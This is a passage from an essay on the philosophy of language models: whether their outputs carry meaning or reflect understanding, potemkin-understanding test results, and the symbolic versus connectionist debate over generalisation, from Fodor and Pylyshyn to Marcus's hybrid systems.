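Training on text selects for predicting text, which is not obviously the same as tracking the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that tuning on human feedback rewards answers for being accurate, a standard that lies outside the text, and that in limited domains prediction alone may select for states that track the world. A sceptic can say that raters reward what they believe, so the tuning may select for pleasing them. This objection is weaker when a program must run correctly or a proof must pass a mechanical check before the model gets its reward, but such checks cover only some of the subjects models write about. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so they disagree with both the robot reply and Searle.

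### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye accept externalism but deny that a word's history is enough to give it meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention determined what she said, although her listeners would naturally have taken her to mean the cricket bat.

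They find the same dependence in pronouns, in words such as "tall" that need a comparison class, and even in the choice of language, since "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. Because any string of characters could have infinitely many interpretations, they conclude that no use of an expression has a meaning unless the speaker has picked out some set of conventions. They argue against Mandelkern and Linzen that a speaker must intend to borrow a word's reference in order to borrow it. They quote Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor.

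The intentions don't have to be conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker's implicit beliefs about words consist of internal concepts that correspond to the words and model what those words contribute to the truth of a sentence. Her implicit intention to say something consists in the corresponding thought explaining her words. They argue that language models have nothing like these beliefs or intentions. The tokeniser cuts text without regard to units of meaning, the model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is intended, and training rewards only the prediction of tokens. They say that a transformer could be processing amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing available to it would distinguish these from text.

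The claim about "bat" is true only of the embedding, since attention then adjusts the vector to the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention by what internal states do. So if the model's internal activity for the animal differs from its activity for the cricket bat, and the difference explains what the model writes next, the model meets much of their definition. They could reply that this activity models relations among words and has nothing to do with animals. The disagreement would then be about what gives an internal state its content, and they would need to answer Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of function.

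Some philosophers think that relations among symbols are enough for at least some meanings. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended such a view for language models in 2022. It is most plausible for logical words. Perhaps to mean *and* is just to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B together, and either one from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND gate has the same structure, and its values may stand for bright and dim or any other pair of states. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express propositions. A larger set of relations allows fewer interpretations, but structure alone never narrows them to one, since someone can always arrange another collection of the same size to fit it. Relations among symbols may therefore help determine meaning, but are unlikely to determine it alone.

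If a language model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. We would do the same with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to spell out Sita's sentence. When a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we take "bat" to mean the animal because the sentence would otherwise be irrelevant and false. This pretence explains how we read a single sentence, but it cannot explain why one answer after another is true. An ant's trail would not keep giving correct replies to new questions, so something in the model must distinguish good answers from bad ones, whatever we call it.

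Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but whose copies of a book still mean what the book means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copying preserves it. They imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English and whose texts have the same statistics, but whose words have wildly different meanings. A model would learn the same weights from those texts as from English ones, so they conclude that meaning makes no difference to the model. In practice, what people mean affects the statistics, since a community that used "cherry" for computers would stop writing it next to "pie". The thought experiment therefore works only if the community's world or interests also differ from ours in a way that keeps the statistics the same. Even then, an externalist can say that the words produced by the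 same weights would refer to different things in the two communities.

### Borrowed content

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* allows that model output can convey meaning to people and traces the meaning to human experience. It compares two routes from a person's situation, h, to claims about the world. On the human route the person consults reliable texts and interprets them, which yields a set of claims P_human(h). On the other route the person writes a prompt, the model produces tokens and the person interprets those, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if it adds nothing that the human route would not have supported:

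P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Any claim outside that set is a hallucination, even if it is true. Two people may also type the same prompt in different situations. If a zoologist and a cricketer both ask how to store a bat for the winter, an answer is safe for both only if it is right for animals and equipment. The paper says that models circumvent the grounding problem because they lack the additional link to the world that people have through experience.

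This is a plausible account of where the meanings come from, but it sets no clear limit on what a model can do with them. The human benchmark is what a "suitably idealised" person could conclude from reliable content. If that person can draw every valid conclusion, a model could prove a new theorem and still be sound. But a correct new proof would be a hallucination if she can conclude only what the texts come close to stating. The paper also calls hallucinations intrinsic to the architecture of language models. That claim needs evidence about the architecture, because the definition of soundness would apply equally well to a careless person.

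### Understanding as internal organisation

Reference and understanding can come apart, as Lucy and Peano show, so a theory of one doesn't settle the other. Beckmann and Queloz begin with an idea that many epistemologists share, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers, each of which requires a different kind of organisation inside a model:

- Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. Anthropic researchers found a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.
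- State-of-the-world understanding connects such representations into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces a list of memorised facts with a compact circuit that produces them, as when a network stops memorising sums and starts to add.

The Golden Gate Bridge representation is most active only when the bridge is the subject, so it isn't merely a detector of landmarks. When the researchers forced its activity to ten times the normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This confirms that the representation affects the output, but such a crude intervention is weaker evidence of what the representation does in ordinary use.

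The tiers make understanding a matter of degree, and different mechanisms in one model may reach different tiers. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) build a definition of understanding on this in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. A model's layers contain many mechanisms of uneven quality that work in parallel, a condition they call polyphony. They compare the model to a jury that works in relays, where new jurors each morning read the notes on a table and add their own. Some jurors are experts and some only count how often a name occurs. Nobody presides, and at the end the jury must give a single verdict.

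They define understanding through "sound circuitry". These are internal states and connections that mirror the parts of a subject that matter for a task, and the model uses them because they do. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from such circuitry. The circuitry must be present, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and it must prevail over competing mechanisms. The depth of a model's understanding is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and its "hold" is how reliably the circuitry controls the output.

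Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one more symptom to ask about when a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has pain, a headache and high blood pressure. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced this answer through an internal representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. When they suppressed that representation, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis whose representation was also active. At least in this case, the model had connected the symptoms through the disease.

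Queloz and Beckmann defend calling this understanding with the example of a doctor who consults a model and must decide when to trust it. Even if she says only that the model matches patterns, they argue, she has to separate patterns that follow the causes of a disease from superficial ones, which is the distinction between understanding and parroting under another name. Their argument shows that the distinction is useful, but not that Searle was wrong, since he would say that a clerk could still work through sound circuitry on paper without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann are openly redesigning the concept of understanding for machines, so a model that meets their definition may still lack what Searle had in mind.

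Under their definition, a wrong answer no longer shows that a model lacks the right circuitry, because that circuitry may have been inactive or outweighed by other mechanisms. In one experiment they cite, by Daking Rai and colleagues, models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A right answer doesn't show that the circuitry is sound either. Another team found that GPT-2 could classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable by relying on actors' names, and swapping the names often reversed the classification.

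### Models that define a concept and misapply it

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly usually assumes that the student can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this assumption holds for machines. Let f be a way of interpreting a concept, which marks every relevant string as a correct or an incorrect use, and let f* be the right interpretation. A "keystone" S is a small set of questions that no person answers correctly without having the right interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

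f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

Potemkin understanding is named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. If models can have it, an exam designed for people is not a valid test of what models understand.

The researchers chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to classify examples of the concept, to generate an example under constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In a separate test, they asked models to produce an example or a non-example, then asked in a new query whether the output was an example of the concept.

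| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Disagrees with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
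| All models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The first three columns of figures cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification and disagreement scores on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so the table halves them to give ordinary error rates. The disagreement average also includes two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini.

Random guessing would get half of the classifications wrong. These models did better, so they had some grasp of the concepts, but much less than the definitions they gave suggest. Claude-3.5 was the best at generating examples but among the least consistent with its own answers afterwards. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3 but worse at editing. These uneven results are hard to reconcile with a model having a single mistaken concept that it applies everywhere.

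Mancoridis and colleagues also had nine models write new questions about concepts they had handled correctly, answer them and grade the answers. About 31% of the grades conflicted with the models' own answers. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on potemkin understanding, since a model may also approve a bad answer. For example, Claude was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but then graded that answer as wrong.

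The comparison with people is the weak part of the study. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. It also criticises the material used to test psychological biases, which came from 40 Reddit posts that experts had labelled. Mancoridis and colleagues do give examples of mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make. Without human scores, though, the data show that a good definition is poor evidence of a model's other abilities, but not how much better it is as evidence of a person's.

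Queloz and Beckmann also dispute the name "Potemkin". In the study's main example, GPT-4o explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme needs the first and third lines to rhyme, ends a third line with "soft" to rhyme with "out", and then correctly says that the two words don't rhyme. They object that a Potemkin village has nothing behind its front, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rule and detect the violation. It may have had the right circuitry for rhyme and failed to use it while writing. But the behaviour also fits a model that never formed such circuitry for writing verse, and only examining the model's internals could show which explanation is right.

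The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer work suggests that related gaps depend heavily on the task and the model. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use it to predict or judge behaviour. On one set of stories, the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points, and the largest was for a Llama model that scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another set, the largest gap was 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at application. Interventions closed part of the gap, which suggests that the models already had some of the ability they had failed to apply.

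*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on versions of solvable problems in which the usual method no longer applied. When a model could solve the original version of a problem, the weakest of nine configurations failed the altered version 36% of the time and the strongest failed 3% of the time. Letting models reason first narrowed the gap between original and altered versions for every model, but never closed it. Some failures fit the potemkin pattern of describing a concept correctly but misapplying it. In one program, the comments correctly described a quantity as an average over a layer, but the calculation used it as a flow through the surface.

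### Which arguments a test could refute

No behaviour could refute the Chinese room argument, because Searle assumed perfect behaviour from the start. For the same reason, a chatbot's mistakes don't confirm it. Behaviour can't test the argument from missing intentions either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the models highly proficient, and better answers would only give readers more occasion for ersatz meaning. A better theory of meaning could count against their argument, as could evidence of internal states that function as intentions. Behavioural tests also can't refute Mandelkern and Linzen's reply, because a model that was wrong about everything Peano did could still refer to him.

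Harnad's argument is partly about behaviour, because he wanted a system that can pick out the things its symbols name. One can test that by showing the system a zebra. New results could also overturn the claims behind the octopus, the parrot without a model of the world and the potemkin study. These claims imply that models will struggle when a situation is unlike anything in the text, or when a task requires them to use what they can recite. But whether models do struggle depends on how much information text contains and what they learn from it in training, so step 4 needs evidence that step 3 can't provide. If a model solves a really new kind of problem, a critic can still deny that it understood the problem, but not on the grounds that it only repeats its training data.

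## Symbolic and connectionist accounts of generalisation

Critics such as Leslie and Bender fault language models for merely manipulating symbols, and Searle imagined a program that follows formal rules perfectly and still understands nothing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known sceptics about these models, makes the opposite criticism. He thinks neural networks break down on unfamiliar cases because they don't manipulate symbols by formal rules at all.

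The two complaints use the word "symbol" differently. In the first, a symbol is any mark that means nothing to the machine that handles it. In the second, Marcus means the rule-governed symbols of Harnad's definition, usually called classical symbols. A model could deserve both complaints if its tokens mean nothing to it and it also has no rules for them. But the complaints conflict over generalisation. According to the four-step argument, a system that works by form alone can only repeat its training data, whereas Marcus's remedy for poor generalisation is more processing by form alone.

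### Rules that work for any value

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions. Each expression is a structure of symbols, which are physical patterns. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object, as a computer uses a file name to open a file.

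Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis states that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that someone could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim, and a network with general intelligence but no symbol system inside it would refute the claim of necessity.

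Their definition also lets a symbol designate any expression whatsoever. The arbitrariness that looks like a defect in the four-step argument is therefore a design requirement here, and it helps to explain why rules reach so far. Take a rule for reversing a pair:

(x, y) → (y, x)

The letters x and y are variables, places that any symbol can fill. A machine that follows the rule swaps whatever symbols fill the two places, so it can reverse (cat, dog), (7, 3) or a pair of newly invented words. A machine with a stored list of reversed pairs could reverse only the pairs on its list.

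English has a rule of this kind for the past tense. Marcus's *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Hardly anyone has met the verb "outgorbachev" before, and it sounds like few others, but a speaker who knows to add "-ed" can form its past tense.

The difficulty with symbolic systems is that somebody has to supply the rules. Browning and LeCun recall in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that early researchers could easily program rules for logic but not for vague everyday concepts. A neural network can learn from pictures to recognise chairs, even though nobody can say exactly what a chair is. Researchers dispute whether a network can also learn something as exact as reversing a pair.

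### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Connectionism became popular again in the 1980s, when researchers found better ways to train networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist network could not be the right model of the human mind. They accepted that both sides believe in internal states that stand for things, but objected that these states have no parts in a connectionist model.

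A system that knows "A and B" should be able to conclude "A". In a classical machine, the expression for "A and B" contains the expression for "A", and one rule extracts it for any A and B. In a typical network of the time, one unit stood for "A and B" and another for "A", and activity spread from the first to the second because training had strengthened the connection between them. Strengthening that connection did not help the network infer "C" from "C and D".

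One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments is from productivity, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences with limited means. Nobody understands infinitely many sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limits of memory and attention, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Connectionists pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most people can't follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also nests one clause inside another.

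They added that a classical machine can get more memory without any change to its program, whereas a network of their day could get more only by adding units, which changes its connections. This point applies less well to language models. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of them, uses the same weights at every position, so it can use the extra information in a longer text without new connections. It may still handle long texts badly if it was trained only on short ones.

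Fodor and Pylyshyn's other main argument, which needs no assumption about infinity, is that human abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. An English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might be able to say only one of these, because they could have memorised any entry without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers can say both because the sentences consist of the same parts in the same kind of structure, and each part contributes the same meaning to both. Thoughts are systematic too, they argued, so thoughts must also have parts. They expected animals' abilities to be systematic as well, and thought it would be very odd if an animal could learn to pick the picture with the square above the triangle but not the one with the triangle above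 the square.

*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. If a network can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a classical symbol system, it offers no alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as implementations. They observed that an ordinary computer is also made of connected switches, yet we explain what it does with data by describing its program.

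Classical structure makes systematicity easy to achieve but doesn't guarantee it, so the argument proves less about classical systems than it seems to. A programmer could write a grammar whose symbols have parts but in which John can only be the lover and the girl only the loved one. The second half of the dilemma matters far more to psychologists than to anyone asking whether language models generalise. A network that had learned to implement a symbol system would be a weak rival to the classical theory, but it would generalise as well as the system it implemented.

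### Storing a sentence by multiplication

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, set out to show that patterns of activity can have parts without being classical expressions. The obvious way to combine two patterns is to add them, but "John" plus "the girl" gives the same sum whoever loves whom. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, therefore multiplied each item, which he called a filler, by a pattern for the role it plays, and added up the results:

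s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here f₁ fills the role r₁, f₂ fills the role r₂, and the sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let John be (2, 1), the girl (1, 3), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). These values are invented for the example. Each product has four numbers:

| What the pattern stands for | Calculation | Result |
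|---|---|---|
| John as lover | (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| The girl as loved one | (1, 3) ⊗ (1, −1) | 1, −1, 3, −3 |
| "John loves the girl" | Sum of the two rows above | 3, 1, 4, −2 |
| "The girl loves John" | Same method with the roles exchanged | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

The two sentences now have different patterns. To find the lover in "John loves the girl", we split the pattern into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, −2) and multiply each pair by the role of lover, (1, 1). The first pair gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and the second gives 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. Dividing both results by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (2, 1), the vector for John. The same steps with the role of loved one give (1, 3), the vector for the girl.

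The method works the same way for any filler. If the pattern for Mary is (5, −2), the same multiplications will store her as the lover and retrieve her, even though the network has never processed that pattern before. A role therefore works like a variable and a filler like its value. Smolensky showed that retrieval is exact as long as the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Once there are more roles than the network can keep distinct, retrieval gets gradually worse as roles are added.

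In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts are not really there. When a classical machine stores "John loves the girl", it also stores "John", and a rule can act on that part directly. The four numbers 3, 1, 4 and −2 do not contain 2, 2, 1, 1 or 1, −1, 3, −3 as separate pieces. A connectionist can answer that the parts still affect what happens next, because a fixed operation can extract them. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's model among several proposed as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and says it is generally unclear whether they succeed.

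Whether the parts count as real matters little for generalisation, provided that the operation works for new fillers. *Systematicity* compared people with simulated networks and found that two widely used kinds generalised less than people did, while networks built on tensor products overcame this limitation. But the designers of such networks choose the multiplication in advance, so although Smolensky's work refutes the claim that no network can combine parts systematically, it doesn't show that a network trained to predict text will learn to do so.

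### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus showed in 1998 that neural networks can fail to generalise even a very simple function. In Hoffmann's interview with him, *Not on the Best Path*, he recalls training small networks with one hidden layer on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged. He trained them only on even numbers, written in binary. The networks succeeded on some even numbers they had not seen, but systematically failed on odd ones.

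Suppose a network has four input units and four output units, one for each binary digit. It is trained to copy its input, but only on even numbers such as 0010 (2), 0110 (6) and 1010 (10). It is then given 1011 (11). A person who had seen the same examples would probably answer 1011, but the network will tend to answer 1010, because every training example ended in 0.

The failure follows from the rule that changes the weights. After each example, standard training changes the weight of a connection by

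Δw = η × δ × x

where η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer chooses. The activity of the unit that the connection comes from is x. The error signal, δ, measures how far and in which direction the activity of the unit at the other end should change. If η is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and x is 1, the weight changes by 0.05. If x is 0, the change is 0 whatever the error. Since the last digit of an even number is always 0, the connections from the last input unit never change at all, and after a million examples they still have the random values they started with.

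The last output unit's correct value is 0 in every training example, so the update rule adjusts its other connections until it stays near 0 for every input, even those where it should be 1. The network learns to copy a 1 in the other positions, but this doesn't help with the last one, because each weight change depends only on the activity and the error signal at the two ends of that connection. Marcus calls this the "localism" of network training, and he thinks it is why networks fail on outliers, his term for cases far from their training examples.

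"Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and then write 0" agree on every training example, so the data favour neither rule, and the network made no logical mistake in learning the second. People prefer the first because of an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The experiment shows that this kind of network has a different inductive bias from people.

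Changing the network's design can remove the failure. If a network reads one digit at a time and uses the same weights for each, it learns from the first three positions how to copy a 1, and then copies a 1 in the last position too. Transformers share weights in this way. The update rule still limits them, because the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text can't learn from examples. Marcus's result therefore soundly explains one kind of failure, but whether it applies to a language model depends on which weights the model's components share.

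### Learning to combine words

Two decades later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested more powerful networks on a task much closer to language. Their SCAN data set, published in 2018, contains about 20,000 simple commands, such as "jump twice and walk left", each paired with the actions that carry it out. They trained recurrent networks, the standard design for language before transformers, on some commands and tested them on others. The table shows the best accuracy on four of the tests, rounded.

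| Commands in the test | What the network had practised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | The other commands | Over 99% |
| "Turn left" in combinations | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | 90% |
| "Jump" in combinations | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | 1% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | Commands that need up to 22 actions | 21% |

A network that could carry out "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected the same failure from someone who had only memorised a phrase book. The network did better with "turn left", perhaps because commands such as "walk left" also include a turn to the left. Training had therefore included that action in combination with others, but had included jumping only on its own. The result resembles the failure on odd numbers, because in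 both cases success required an output in a setting where training had never called for it.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a standard transformer can learn to combine words if it gets practice at doing so. They used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks and must do each from its own examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe the difference formally. Ordinary training fits one function f(x) to one set of examples. In the kind of meta-learning that Lake and Baroni used, the network computes

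f(x, D)

where D contains the examples for the current task and x is the new question. The network's weights stay the same from one test task to the next, but D changes. Since a word may have a different meaning in each task, the network can't succeed by memorising what words mean and has to work it out from D.

Lake and Baroni also gave people a task of this kind. For example, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for doing something three times, so that "dax fep" means three red circles. People gave the answer that follows from the rules about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and both made similar kinds of mistakes. On SCAN, networks trained by meta-learning made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands, but they failed completely on commands that needed longer outputs than any they had been trained on.

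The experiment removes one reason to think that engineers must build compositionality in. The transformer contained no explicit rules, and the change in its results came from its training. A critic can fairly say that the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the network was generalising to new cases of a familiar kind, where each case was a whole small language. Its failure with longer outputs supports this reading.

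Griffiths and colleagues illustrate how a network's generalisations depend on the tasks it practises. A network that learns many categories defined by shape will then treat a new category as defined by shape, whereas one trained to sort by colour acquires a bias towards colour. They also describe language models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt as a form of meta-learning, because ordinary text contains many small tasks. This would explain how a model trained only to predict words could get practice at combining them without anyone designing exercises for it.

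### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake, Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Taylor Webb use these results to propose a settlement of the old dispute. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. One can explain how a bird flies by describing the aerodynamics that any flying thing must exploit, or the feathers and muscles that this bird uses. Similarly, Marr's computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be, while his algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses. A third level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps.

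On this proposal, logic and grammar describe the problem a speaker or language model has to solve, and neural networks describe how people and machines approximately solve it. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that the mind uses symbols at the algorithmic level because people can combine ideas and produce new ones. Griffiths and colleagues answer that networks now do similar things, so these abilities are no longer good evidence that human minds contain symbols. In one study, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data. Later models can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination that is unlikely to have been in their training data.

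Connectionists point out that people are less systematic than the classical symbolic theory suggests. Both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. On some tasks, networks trained by meta-learning are better than purely symbolic models at predicting people's mixture of correct answers and mistakes.

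Griffiths and colleagues accept that clear gaps remain. A child learns a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large models train on trillions, and models trained on as few words as a child are much less capable. A misspelling or a change of tone can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They also concede that networks show these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems generated, including language, computer code and mathematics.

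Their account leaves open how closely a network approximates the rules. A network might add correctly up to twenty digits and fail at thirty. Describing it as an adder would wrongly predict success at thirty, so the description is known to be accurate only over the range where someone has tested it. Marcus similarly tells Hoffmann that approximating a function is not the same as learning it. The account also doesn't rule out that networks implement symbol systems, which was one side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. Griffiths and colleagues say that showing this would require evidence from inside the networks, where researchers have found some circuits that work much like symbol processing.

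*Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) treats symbols as conventions, much as Saussure treated words. It suggests studying how well a system accepts, invents and changes these conventions, rather than looking for symbols inside the machine. On this view, the ability to use symbols comes in degrees. Language models of the time could conjugate an unfamiliar verb after reading its definition, but showed little sign of redefining a word to reach a goal. The paper also quotes the mathematician Paul Cohen, who said that he never managed to analyse proofs as a game with symbols on paper. If expert mathematicians don't reason that way, formal rules may describe finished proofs better than how people find them.

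### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Marcus recommends hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, in which a neural network recognises patterns and a classical program does the reasoning and planning. In the interview with Hoffmann, he compares this division to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. His example of a successful system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he classes as neurosymbolic. He adds that combining networks with classical programs would not be enough to build a machine that can observe something and work out how it functions.

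Browning and LeCun disagree with Marcus about whether the ability to manipulate symbols must be built in. They wrote when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were new. Asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, DALL-E sometimes combined the right elements in the wrong way, drawing a pink beagle or putting the harness on the squirrel. Marcus takes such errors as evidence that the system has no grasp of how the parts of a sentence fit together. Browning and LeCun regarded them as a problem that better training might fix. They argue that people invented symbols as tools for communication and learned to use them, so a machine might learn to use them too, without a built-in module for manipulating them.

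In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that events had proved him right. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 can write a computer program, run it and use the result in their answers. The interpreter that runs the program is a classical symbol system, so Marcus counts the combination as a hybrid. If a model does better with the interpreter than without it, he sees this as evidence that networks need help from symbols.

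He is right that the combination is a hybrid, and that an interpreter multiplies large numbers more reliably than a network does. But the interpreter only runs the program the network writes. The network has to recognise that a problem calls for a program and then write a correct one, with variables and rules that apply to any value. If the problem is new, writing that program is a case of generalisation, and the network does it without a symbolic module. This fits Browning and LeCun's view that a machine can learn to use symbols as external tools, as a person learns to use a calculator.

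Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about pencil and paper suggests a fairer comparison. Paper extends a person's memory but leaves the steps to the person, whereas an interpreter carries out every step. Success with an interpreter is therefore weak evidence about whether the network could follow the rule itself. A reasoning model that writes out its steps as plain text is closer to a person with paper, because the text stores intermediate results but the network must still produce each step. Measuring the network's contribution would require comparing the same model with and without the interpreter.

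In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus reports an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle also used in an Apple study of reasoning models. The player must move a stack of blocks without placing a larger one on a smaller one. The researchers compared vision-language-action models, which are relatives of language models that control robots, with a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others always failed. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

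These figures are good evidence that explicit planning carries over to larger versions of a puzzle. They are weaker evidence about what networks can learn, because the hybrid was, as Marcus says, "purpose-built", which gave it an advantage on the puzzle it was designed for. He would prefer a general-purpose system that works out for itself what each task requires. He calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, "genuinely impressive", though he says it still makes plenty of mistakes. A language model that wrote a planner for an unfamiliar puzzle would come closer to what he wants than the Tufts system does, but the symbolic rules would then have come from the network.

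## How token numbers become structured representations

Marcus's hybrid systems get their rules from a programmer. A language model starts training with a numbered list of tokens and tables of random values, so any structure inside it has to develop during training. If the trained model were disordered inside, that would be a reason to expect it to generalise poorly, and researchers can check how disordered it is in several ways.

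### Renumbering the vocabulary

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, write the probability that a model gives to a text as

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = T(E(x₁), …, E(xₙ))

Here the x's are tokens, E looks up each token's embedding, and T is the rest of the network. We can use this formula to check step by step that a model's output stays the same when we reshuffle its token numbers along with the matching rows of its tables.

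Suppose we swap the numbers of "un" and "h", which are 359 and 71 in the example from Keller and Eisenmann. "Unhappiness" now reaches the model as 71, 359, 66291. If we also swap rows 71 and 359 of the embedding table, the lookup returns the same three vectors in the same order, and every later layer does the same calculation. If we also swap the same two rows of the matrix that produces the scores, "un" gets its old score under its new number. The same is true of any reshuffling of the vocabulary.

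The numbering makes no difference during training either, because training adjusts a token's row according to the texts in which the token occurs. Reshuffling the token numbers before training, and the random starting values to match, produces the same model with its rows in a different order. If "cherry" and "strawberry" have similar vectors after training, the similarity must come from relations in the data and from the way the network learns.

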